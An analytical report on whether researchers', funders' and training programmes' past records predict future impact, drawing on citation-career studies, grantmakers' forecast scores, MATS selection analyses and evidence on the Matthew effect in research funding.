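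The choice of scientists probably matters too. The 2,887 physicists were about 1% of those in the database, and people who have survived 20 years of academic selection are likely to be more alike than beginners, which makes luck look more important. Janosov and colleagues excluded fewer people. Neither study matches a researcher with three papers well, but the more pessimistic physics figures seem the better guide because AI safety funders mostly choose among people whom training programmes and employers have already selected.

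### Talent or reputation

M. V. Simkin doubts that *Q* measures talent at all. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. In the first round, citations went to papers at random. In later rounds, the scientists mostly copied citations from the round before, and were more likely to copy those of authors who already had many. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The chance would have been about 0.2% if citations had gone to papers purely at random.

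Scientists do copy citations. Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced misprints as they spread between reference lists, and estimated that about 80% of citations are copies. A made-up reference in a publisher's template has collected 400 citations because authors forgot to delete it. Simkin accepts that citing isn't completely random, since 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most-cited 1% of mathematicians. But his simulation shows that a lasting personal factor can appear in the data even when nobody is more talented than anyone else.

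Sinatra and colleagues' partial answer was that *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, found this unconvincing. He estimated that the sample contained 25 laureates, only five of whom were among the 25 physicists with the highest *Q*, and put the correlation between *Q* and winning the prize at 0.19. He also pointed out that readers rate popular books hardly any higher than obscure ones, with a correlation of 0.02.

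The objection about Nobel Prizes is much weaker than it sounds. If *Q* had nothing to do with the prize, the top 25 would have contained about 0.2 laureates rather than five. Simkin later revised his own figure in *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021), which treated laureates as the people at the very top of a continuous ranking by the prize committee. It estimated a correlation of 0.65 between *Q* and that ranking, with a 95% range of 0.54 to 0.74. That still leaves more than half of the variation in *Q* unexplained, and reputation may influence prize committees too.

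Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected a scientist's institution or education. If copying explains *Q*, a famous researcher's next papers will also be widely cited, so the record will be very reliable even though the researcher is no better than anyone else. High reliability shows a donor that a measure will repeat, which is necessary but not sufficient for it to reflect skill.

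### Software careers

In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (September 2026), Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate a lasting personal factor from momentum that wears off. They followed programmers who publish packages, which are pieces of code that other software can build on, and measured each project's impact by how many other packages depended on it, usually after five years. About 63% of projects had none, so the data resemble grantmaking more closely than citation data do.

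As in physics, a programmer's biggest hit could come at almost any point in their career, with a slight tendency to come early. Ibrahim and Zaki compared projects close together in a career with projects far apart. If success only gives the next project a temporary boost, the resemblance between projects should fade to zero as they get further apart, but if programmers have lasting differences, it should level off above zero. It levelled off at about 0.25, so lasting differences explained about 25% of the variance in impact, and luck and temporary boosts explained the rest.

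It is less clear how much of the persistence was momentum. In the main analysis, the lasting factor accounted for 19% of the persistence, just short of the 20% threshold the researchers had set in advance for calling the factor genuine. Part of the problem was a gap of more than two years in the data on dependencies, which they had filled by interpolation. When they removed the affected measurements, the figure rose to 100% in one half of the sample and 35% in the other. They also warn that the lasting factor includes visibility and position on the platform as well as skill.

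Their most useful result for donors is a direct check on reliability. They randomly split each programmer's projects into two halves and correlated the average impact of the halves. The correlation was 0.29 for programmers with at least three projects and 0.53 for those with at least ten. A full record is more reliable than half of one, and if *r* is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the whole is 2*r* / (1 + *r*), which gives 0.45 and 0.69. With luck and momentum together accounting for 75% of the variance, the earlier formula predicts at least 0.77 for the group with ten or more projects, so it seems to overestimate reliability slightly. Anyone with a list of scored grants could do the same test.

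Ibrahim and Zaki also compared about 420 programmers' projects from before 2020 with their projects from 2023 onward, after ChatGPT arrived. A programmer's rank in the first period was at best a rough guide to their rank in the second. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.30, compared with 0.40 in a comparison group whose careers were split at 2017. Noise in short careers explains part of this weakness, and the researchers found no clear sign that AI had changed the role of luck.

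### Why nobody knows the figure for AI safety

The table shows how much depends on luck's share. The last row is invented, and the software row counts momentum as luck.

| Measure | Luck's share | Reliability after 1 work | 5 works | 10 works | 20 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in theoretical computer science (Janosov and colleagues) | 52% | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Use of software packages (Ibrahim and Zaki) | 75% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
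| Citations in physics (Sinatra and colleagues) | 82% | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| A very noisy measure | 95% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

When luck's share is 95%, ten works give a reliability of only 0.34, and it takes 76 to reach 0.8. A weight of 20 past bets implies about the same share for a funder's hits, because one grant then has a reliability of 1/21, or about 0.05. In the example of the 60 funders, where skilled funders have twice as many hits as ordinary ones, luck's share of a single grant's result is over 98%. So records of rare hits can be far noisier than records of citations, even when differences in skill are large.

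Donors want to predict counterfactual impact, but nobody can say which row of the table it belongs in. Calculating luck's share would require measuring the impact of many projects by the same people, and specialists can't agree even on whether RLHF did more good than harm. If evaluators scored impact anyway, noise in their judgments would lower the scores' reliability, while a shared bias, such as a liking for famous names, would raise it without making the scores more accurate.

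Luck's share also depends on the scale used. The career studies use logarithms, which treat going from 10 citations to 100 as the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000. But a donor who wants to do as much good as possible cares about the total, and the largest successes add the most to it. Recalculating the physics figures with citations instead of their logarithms raises luck's share from 82% to 89%. It would rise further if the value of AI safety work is more heavy-tailed than citations, as funders who look for hits believe.

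Another difficulty is that the formula assumes each work's luck is independent, so that it averages out, but most AI safety bets have benefited from the same boom in AI. A split-half test would not detect this shared luck, because both halves would have benefited.

Even a very reliable proxy may be a poor measure of impact. Suppose a researcher's citation record is two standard deviations above average, with a reliability of 0.82. If the personal factor behind citations has a correlation of 0.65 with the ability to reduce risk, the same value as Simkin's estimate for Nobel committees, the researcher's expected ability is 1.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.2, the expected ability is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Nobody has measured that correlation for AI safety, and it could even be negative for work that mainly makes AI systems more capable.

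Short records may deserve more trust in AI safety than in physics because skill may vary more between people. The field is young, good research directions are hard to recognise, and academic selection has had less time to remove weak researchers. Sempere had the impression that experienced grantees did better, which fits this view, though his search method may have exaggerated the difference. Until someone measures reliability directly, a donor could try weights of 10 and 100 and see whether the decision changes.

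### When the best records belong to the wrong people

These calculations all assume that luck is equally variable for everyone. If so, a better record always indicates greater skill, although the difference in skill is smaller than it appears. But if some people's results depend much more on luck than others', the very best records can indicate less skill than merely good ones.

In this invented example, everyone's score is skill plus luck. Skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Luck has a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of people and 3 for the other 10%, who are no more or less skilled.

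| Score | Expected skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 |

Someone who scores 3 probably has a good deal of skill and luck that varies by an ordinary amount. Almost everyone who scores 6 belongs to the group with unusually variable luck, so a donor should expect more skill from someone who scored 2 than from someone who scored 6.

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains a model of this kind that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. In the model, early success leads to more success, and how strongly it does so varies more between people than skill does. The top performers are therefore mostly people whose early luck was strongly reinforced. The "second best", just below them, have the highest average skill.

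Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 musical acts in the US singles charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45, while acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. They recommend that record labels sign the second group. They also surveyed academics about the impact of papers in management and psychology. Among papers with moderately high citation counts, especially in management, those with more citations sometimes received fewer votes for impact. The survey was exploratory, but it is another reason to be careful about ranking researchers by citations.

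Repeated selection can have a similar effect. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of those who survive each round may rise at first and then fall. This can happen when luck persists from one round to the next and is occasionally enormous, because eventually only the enormously lucky are left. A researcher who wins a fellowship, then a grant, a job and a larger grant has gone through this kind of selection if each selector relied on the same early success.

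Such a reversal could happen in AI safety, where one well-received paper or a place in the right group can bring funding, collaborators and attention (cumulative advantage). But nobody has tested whether the field's most famous researchers are less able than those just below them, and it would be a mistake to assume so, because the reversal disappears if luck varies about equally for everyone or if differences in skill are large enough. A donor can reasonably conclude that an extraordinary success should be discounted more than a good one, and that people with solid but unspectacular records deserve more attention than they usually get.

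The same problem affects forecasters who become famous for predicting something unlikely. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They tested this in two laboratory experiments and on professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal data covered three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The people who succeeded by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, adds that the analyst with the most accurate extreme forecasts had the worst record overall.

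This happens because people who often make extreme predictions correctly predict more extreme events. Imagine 100 forecasters with no foresight, predicting a crash that happens in one year out of 20. Eighty cautious forecasters predict a crash 5% of the time, and 20 reckless ones predict one half the time. When the crash comes, four of the cautious forecasters and ten of the reckless ones will have predicted it, so 71% of those who got it right are reckless. Over many years, the cautious forecasters are right about 90% of the time and the reckless ones 50%.

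This weakens Matthews's argument, which relies on the people who saw early that AI would be important. A correct prediction that most experts rejected is much more impressive from someone who rarely makes such predictions than from someone who makes them all the time. The early misses of Yudkowsky and the Extropians suggest that some of the field's founders made such predictions fairly often. But the consensus on interest rates and inflation is usually sensible, whereas the consensus about AI in 2015 turned out to be badly wrong. Being right more often than not is also a poor standard for warnings about disasters, because a forecaster who gives three false alarms and one correct warning may save many lives.

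This objection applies less to Cotra and Wildeford. Their places in the 2025 survey depended on their scores across all its questions, so a single bold guess would not have been enough.

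## Checking the judgement of funders and training programmes

Cotra and Wildeford did well across many questions, and funders can build the same kind of record. A grantmaker who has three hits in ten years may make hundreds of small predictions in that time, such as whether a grantee will hire a director by June. Each one is weak evidence of the grantmaker's judgement, but together they provide far more data than the three hits. Funders and training programmes can also check what happened to the people and projects they turned down. If the rejected applicants did as well as the accepted ones, the selection and support probably made little difference.

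### Scoring forecasts

To calculate a Brier score, an evaluator takes the probability someone gave to each event, subtracts 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the result, and averages the squares. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The score combines two qualities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from the ones that don't. Suppose three grantmakers predict which of the same ten grantees will meet a milestone, and five do.

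| Forecasts | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% for five, of whom four succeed, and 20% for five, of whom one succeeds | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% and 0% for the same two groups | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The first grantmaker is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between the grantees. The second sorts them fairly well and knows how often the sorting will be wrong. The third sorts them equally well but is overconfident, and so gets a worse score. In general,

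Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of all the events that happened. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group of events happened and *b*. When half of the events happen, the last term is 0.25, which is also the highest possible resolution.

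### Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions

Open Philanthropy staff who recommended a grant could add predictions to their internal write-up, each with a probability and a date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 as true or false. The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for guessing 50% every time. With 743 forecasts, chance would typically move the score by less than 0.01, so the advantage of 0.033 is probably real, though it is less certain than this comparison suggests because predictions about the same grant tend to come true or fail together.

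The forecasts did well mainly on calibration. Resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, and the formula then gives a miscalibration of about 0.004. A grantmaker would have the same resolution if they divided milestones into two equal groups, and 69% were met in one group and 31% in the other. Forecasts like these are useful, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about which grantees will deliver. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting study, scored 0.21, although they answered different questions and could revise their forecasts.

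Prieto reports that Muehlhauser suspected resolution was low because good resolution takes careful research, and staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a prediction. Staff may also have preferred to write predictions about things they were unsure of, in which case the low figure partly reflects their choice of questions.

Staff were overconfident when they felt almost certain. Events to which they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time. Only eight of those predictions had resolved, but that is enough to suspect more than bad luck. If each event really had a 95% chance, the probability that three or more of the eight would not happen is less than 1%. Events to which staff gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time.

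The biggest problem is that the people who made the predictions usually scored them too, because they were the ones in touch with the grantees. Without meaning to, they could have chosen easy questions or scored unclear results in their own favour. If a typical forecast was 70%, wrongly scoring about 60 of the 743 predictions this way would account for the whole advantage over constant guessing.

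Another 602 predictions were due but had no true-or-false score, often because staff were waiting to score them until they considered renewing the grant. These are unlikely to be a random sample, but they would need an average Brier score of about 0.29, which is worse than guessing, to cancel the advantage in the predictions that staff scored.

A more serious limitation for a donor interested in AI safety is that the results cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare and COVID-19 vaccines. A quarter of the cause areas scored no better than 0.25, and Prieto did not say which ones. Some of the predictions were also about the organisation's own opinions. One gave an 80% chance that staff would want to renew the grant, which staff can make come true.

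### GiveWell's predictions

GiveWell, which mostly funds global health programmes, describes a similar exercise in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). It made 660 grant-related forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Events it gave a 10 to 20% chance, averaging 17%, happened 25% of the time, and events it thought likely happened slightly less often than it expected. Its staff were therefore a little overconfident in both directions, much like Open Philanthropy's. GiveWell gave no Brier score, so readers cannot compare the two organisations' resolution.

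GiveWell learned more from forecasts it could not score. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water-treatment programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but it did not update the estimate in time. It concluded that its staff and the organisations it works with are often too optimistic about how long things take.

GiveWell publishes the forecasts for individual grants and has posted some on Metaculus, a public website where outsiders can make their own predictions. This is a good partial remedy for self-scoring, because outsiders can notice when a researcher has scored a result generously. GiveWell planned to repeat its analysis every year, but neither organisation seems to have published an overall score since.

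Coefficient Giving probably has enough data to do so for AI safety alone. In 2022, write-ups contained three to eight predictions each. At that rate, the 200 or more grants its technical AI safety team made in 2025 would have produced 600 to 1,600 predictions. An outsider could score a random sample of 100 to check whether staff had scored their own predictions too leniently.

### Accurate forecasts and rare hits

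An excellent Brier score on AI safety milestones would not show that a funder can find hits, because a funder could get one by choosing only mediocre projects and accurately predicting that they would hire staff and publish reports on time.

Asking staff to forecast hits directly would help less than it seems, because the Brier score hardly separates good forecasters from mediocre ones when events are rare. Suppose 2% of a funder's grants become hits. A grantmaker who gives every grant a 2% chance can expect a score of 0.0196. A much better grantmaker knows which half of the grants will contain all the hits, and gives each grant in that half a 4% chance and the rest 0%. This grantmaker could double the hit rate by funding only the better half, but their expected score improves only to 0.0192, and it would take many thousands of grants to detect the difference.

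Milestone forecasts can show that a funder understands its grantees and knows the limits of its knowledge. A funder without these qualities would be a worrying choice for a donor, but recognising a future MATS among a dozen student projects may take a different skill.

By 2018, Open Philanthropy had decided that following each grant closely wasn't worth the effort. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explained that when a grant with a 50% chance of working fails, staff shouldn't necessarily change their minds about anything. They chose to have informal calls with grantees about every six months, and to score their own predictions when they considered a renewal. It is reasonable not to read much into a single grant, but if only 30 of 100 such grants succeeded, staff would learn a lot. Scoring every grant is therefore most useful when individual results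 are weak evidence, because the pattern only shows up across many of them.

Davis also gives an example of a misleading milestone. One grant helped 58 Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States, well short of the goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy decided not to renew it. Two of the participating farms then secured visas for 59 Haitian farmers on their own. The grant would have counted as a failure if judged by a prediction about its first year, although the programme may have had a lasting effect.

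### Forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals

One set of forecasts does concern AI safety alone. *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money in July 2026. The company's AI forecaster estimated the chance that outsiders would visibly rely on each project's new work by the end of 2028. ControlAI, a campaign group, would count as successful if its public statements listed 250 parliamentarians from Europe and other rich democracies outside the United States. Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, would count as successful if two leading AI companies or government institutes documented using them in official tests.

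The forecaster considered three possible contributions from a donor to each project. It produced all 54 forecasts for $57, which is far cheaper than asking a grantmaker. These are six of the 18:

| Proposal | Amount sought | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance if the donor gives it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
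| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

The rows are hard to compare because some targets are much more ambitious than others, and FutureSearch warns against reading their order as a ranking. Outside uptake is also only a proxy for impact, though a better one than citations because whoever takes up the work has to risk something on it.

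No outcomes are available yet. When they are, they will be a better test of the baseline forecasts than of the estimated effects of funding. The forecasts add up to about 5.9 successes if the donor funds none of the 18 projects and 8.5 if the donor funds them all. Chance alone would typically move the total by about two, so the final count may not clearly fit one set of forecasts better than the other. Each project will also receive only one amount of money, so nobody will observe what it would have done with another.

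FutureSearch also asked a general-purpose Claude agent to forecast three of the proposals. For GPAI Policy Lab without the donor's money, Claude forecast 28% and FutureSearch's own forecaster 11%. That 17-point difference is slightly larger than the 16-point gain FutureSearch expects from $2.47 million. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but it also found that GPAI Policy Lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel, which FutureSearch's forecaster had missed.

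FutureSearch reports that its forecaster beats all the leading general-purpose agents on thousands of other questions. FutureSearch sells the forecaster, so a donor may want to wait for the results. Meanwhile, a grantmaker could write down their own probabilities for the same 18 outcomes. Comparing the two sets of forecasts in 2029 would show whether human judgement had added anything.

### Comparing the people just above and below a cutoff

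Forecasts can test what funders know about their grantees, but not whether a training programme helps its participants. To judge that, an evaluator needs to know how similar people did without the programme. Comparing the people a programme accepted with those it rejected doesn't separate how much the programme helped from how well it chose.

Suppose 80% of a programme's alumni work in AI safety 18 months after they applied, compared with 40% of rejected applicants. If 65% of the alumni would have found this work anyway, the programme's help explains 15 percentage points of the difference and its selection explains the other 25. Both could be valuable, since good selection saves employers time. But a donor who credited the training with all 40 points would estimate its effect at almost three times its actual size.

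An evaluator can remove most of the difference in ability by comparing the last people accepted with the first people rejected. The closer two applicants are to the cutoff, the more their results depended on luck, such as which reviewer read their application. Researchers have used such comparisons to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators.

Finding enough people is difficult. This table shows how many a study would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a conventional two-sided 5% test.

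| In AI safety without the programme | In AI safety with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | About 80 |
| 70% | 80% | About 290 |
| 75% | 80% | About 1,090 |

MATS offered places to about 120 people for summer 2026 and put about 63 more on a waiting list. If none of those 63 eventually got in, an evaluator could compare them with the 63 lowest-ranked people who did. The evaluator would need two cohorts of that size to detect the largest effect in the table, five to detect the middle one, and about 17 to detect the smallest.

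People just above the cutoff may still be slightly stronger than people just below it. Regression discontinuity corrects for this by estimating how outcomes change with application scores on each side of the cutoff, then measuring the jump between the two lines at the cutoff. If the scores are spread evenly, this takes about four times as many people as comparing the two groups directly. Detecting the largest effect would therefore take about 325 people in each group, so most programmes would have to pool their data.

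Each MATS mentor ranks their own applicants, so the programme has no single cutoff. Someone on a popular mentor's waiting list may be stronger than someone another mentor accepted, so an evaluator would have to compare people within each mentor's list. Rejected applicants may also join a rival programme. A study would then measure the advantage of MATS over the next best option, which is arguably what a donor choosing between programmes wants to know.

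### What the training programmes have published

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's training programmes. She or he found that none had published a comparison of this kind or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and none had stated its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role. Only AI Safety Camp, which spends at most $300,000 a year, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

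Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp had probably commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that outsiders might judge a programme's impact less well than a specialist funder. He has a point about expertise, given how much specialists disagree about RLHF, though counting how many people found jobs takes much less knowledge of AI. But other donors can't use an unpublished evaluation, and Coefficient Giving has supported MATS since its first summer, so it has a reason to defend its own record.

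Some commenters proposed going further and choosing between nearly equal applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that the top mentors volunteer their time and expect to choose the best people, and that the field has too few years left to risk weaker cohorts. These are good reasons not to impose a lottery on mentors, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which would leave every cohort unchanged. The auditor pointed out that such a study could begin with public career profiles. Applicants' scores are private, so programmes would still need consent or another legal basis for using them.

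Someone who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a harder objection. He argued that programmes mainly exist for their few best participants, who may have more impact than everyone else combined, and that a study of the cutoff reveals nothing about them. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right. A donor can use a cutoff study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but the study is a poor guide to whether the programme should exist.

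Even a perfect study of participants would not show who would otherwise have filled their jobs. If an equally good candidate would have taken an alumnus's post, the field has gained nothing from the placement. The auditor suggested asking employers whom they would have hired instead, which seems sensible and easy to add. By one estimate, research programmes may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, so competition for junior posts could be considerable.

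The audit soon led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment it had previously shown only to funders, and to say it would try to follow up its rejected applicants from the next cohort.

### The MATS alumni surveys

MATS has published more than most other programmes. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports on a 2024 survey answered by 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and about a quarter said the programme had sped publication up by at least a month.

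Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the 78% hard to interpret, since someone who thinks there is a 20% chance could honestly answer "possibly". Because 54% of alumni are missing from the data, the true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, if the question applied to everyone. Alumni also can't observe how their lives would have gone without the programme. Thirty per cent of respondents would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

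Some individual answers are more convincing. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. A founder is in a good position to know this, though MATS naturally quotes the alumni who give it the most credit.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate and warns that the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. Its summary highlights professional connections and stronger CVs as the main benefits and mentions skills less, but skills come first in its table, with 32 mentions, followed by CVs with 30 and connections with 24.

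The employment figures need checking before anyone relies on them. For one recent cohort, the table lists 94% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at leading AI companies. Those figures are compatible only if nearly every respondent was counted in both categories.

### Did application scores predict performance?

MATS has also examined its own selection in 31 analyses generated on 10 May 2026 (MATS, 2026). They have no named author, but they use internal data and make recommendations for the next round, so they amount to an in-house evaluation. Several of their findings are awkward for the programme, though, which makes the analyses more credible.

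In three cohorts, applicants who did well on the CodeSignal coding test were more likely to be admitted. But among those admitted, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used all the available application information to predict those ratings. This information explained 8% of the variation in a cohort of 57 fellows, 34% in one of 67 and 26% in one of 55. The accompanying text puts the figure below 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three.

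Even these percentages may be too high, because a model with seven inputs would explain about 11% of the variation among 67 people if the inputs were pure noise. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also gives smaller samples for two of the cohorts, 37 and 58 people, and doesn't explain the difference.

A more important problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that the analysts could compare scores with ratings only for people MATS had admitted, who were much more alike than the applicants as a whole. Suppose a score explains 25% of the variation in performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5% purely on that score. Among those admitted, the score would explain only about 4% of the variation. The weak results are therefore compatible with a selection process that is good at excluding unsuitable applicants.

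The same problem affects the coding test, which MATS recommends dropping or giving less weight. Applicants who got in despite a poor score were probably strong in other ways, which would hide any benefit of coding ability among the fellows. MATS may be right to drop the test, but the consistent results from three cohorts are weaker evidence than they seem.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors had usually chosen the fellows they rated, and their scores for different qualities were correlated, perhaps because they had formed one overall impression of each fellow.

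Publications are a more objective measure. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that models based on application data ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, where chance would give 50%. In the two cohorts for which MATS had scored applicants' publication records, that score was the strongest predictor. This is some direct evidence for trusting track records in AI safety, although it may mostly show that people who publish keep publishing. The cohorts had between 21 and 87 people, and the analysts tested each model on the same people they had used to build it, which makes predictions look better than they are.

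The analysts concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Similarly, when a senior researcher looked back at his ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, he had first rated one of the two who had done best somewhat above average and the other below average. This makes it hard to pick future stars, but it makes evaluation easier. If scores are a poor guide to who is better near the cutoff, evaluators can fairly compare the people on either side of it and may not need the more demanding method.

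### Outside reviews of funders

Donors can also look for an independent review of how a funder makes decisions. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reviews the two main funds that were open to ordinary donors and worked on catastrophic risks, including AI. It recommends both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund, which later became the Emerging Challenges Fund, and finds no good reason to prefer either. Part of the case for each was that the reviewers knew of no clearly better alternative.

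*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) openly describes the limits of its review. Giving What We Can, the reviewer, had started the fund and written its public reports, and was part of the same legal entity. It stopped managing the fund's communications partway through the review. Each evaluation took about ten working days of researchers' time, including planning and discussion, and the reviewers had no deep expertise in the subject. For one technical grant, they could follow the reasoning but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

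The reviewers saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's grants or investigations outside the fund, as well as material on the fund's own grants. They were impressed by Longview's network of experts and its attention to what other funders would do. They also checked Longview's forecasts for one grant that was several years old and found that the grantee had met or exceeded expectations. This is encouraging, but it is only one grant, and Longview's own follow-up documents did not include a full check of those forecasts.

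Forecasts were optional at Longview, and in 2023 it checked them only when renewing a grant. Funders are more likely to renew grants that have gone well, so a record built this way would leave out many of the failures. The review had a similar gap, because the reviewers saw only one grant that Longview had seriously considered but not made. They could judge whether the arguments for approved grants were sensible, but had little chance to find out whether Longview had turned down anything better.

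The review of the Long-Term Future Fund found that the fund had a good basic process for choosing among strong applicants, but that it responded slowly and kept sparse records of why its managers had approved grants. Sparse records make it harder for a later evaluator to tell foresight from luck.

According to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can had not evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund or Longview's fund since 2023 and planned to prioritise both. The Long-Term Future Fund has since decided to close, and there seems to be no newer review of Longview's fund. A future reviewer with another ten days could learn more by asking for 20 past applications chosen at random, half of them rejected, and finding out what became of each.

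## Deciding how much money should follow past success

A researcher or funder with a better record than average usually deserves more money than average, but that could mean 10% more or ten times as much. The right amount depends on how much of the record would repeat and how quickly extra money stops being useful.

### The case for proven people

Coefficient Giving has a policy of hits-based giving, which means that if the possible benefit is large enough, it will fund work that may well fail. Funders can rarely get strong evidence that an unusual project will work, so they look at the people behind it. Coefficient Giving seeks people with excellent records of "execution or insight".

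Coefficient Giving calls the link between past and future performance one of its most consistent findings, but it gives no data for this, and its examples are mixed. David Baker was already a leader in protein design when Coefficient Giving first funded his lab in 2017, and he won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But MATS began as a side project by students, and Coefficient Giving's staff had worried that Lewis Bollard was too inexperienced. A funder that insisted on strong records would have backed Baker but not MATS or Bollard.

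Funders can also observe execution much sooner than insight. Within a year or two, they can see whether a team hired people, finished the work and published it. They may need a decade to learn whether the team chose the right problem, as with RLHF, or they may never learn. So the "consistent finding" is probably mostly about execution. Suppose one researcher completes 90% of projects and another completes 45%. If their projects are equally important, the first researcher's work is twice as valuable. But if the second researcher's projects are ten times as important, the second's work is five times as valuable, and a funder who relied on completion rates would choose the wrong person.

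Execution may still be the best thing for funders to judge. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Trading Off Upside vs. Track Record* (2012) that a project's chance of success is much easier to assess than how large the success might be. A year after Facebook started, its founder was still describing it as a network for colleges, and one venture capital firm turned down Airbnb because it couldn't tell how big the company would get. If funders can't recognise a huge opportunity in advance, they may do well to choose people who reliably finish things.

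In *Projects, People and Processes* (2017), Karnofsky concluded that backing trusted people was the ideal approach for finding hits. But he said he knew no quick and reliable way to evaluate people, and that choosing the most impressive ones tends to favour those who have already succeeded, in fields that are already popular. That bias is a serious drawback for a funder that wants to support neglected work.

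His partial remedy was a 50/40/10 rule for Open Philanthropy's own grantmakers. He and Cari Tuna wanted to understand and be excited by at least half of each grantmaker's portfolio, and to see how someone with more context might be excited by another 40%. They would defer entirely on the last 10%, as long as the risks were manageable. The rule is sensible because it bases trust in the grants they couldn't judge on the grants they could. It doesn't protect against mistakes that the grantmaker shares with the people checking the work.

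### When a grant creates the record

Suppose two equally good researchers apply for a grant and one narrowly wins. If winning makes the next grant easier to get, the winner will have a better record in ten years, and the funder will seem to have chosen well.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000 each. Applicants who scored above a threshold won, and those just above and just below it were about equally promising. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But the two groups had similar publication and citation records, so measurable results don't explain the winners' advantage. The earlier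 grant may have impressed reviewers or given the winners time to write better proposals.

Some losers also stopped competing. Only 40% of them applied for the next major grant, compared with 59% of the winners. Overall, 10% of the losers and 26% of the winners won it, so the success rate among applicants was 25% for losers and 44% for winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, closing just under a third of the gap.

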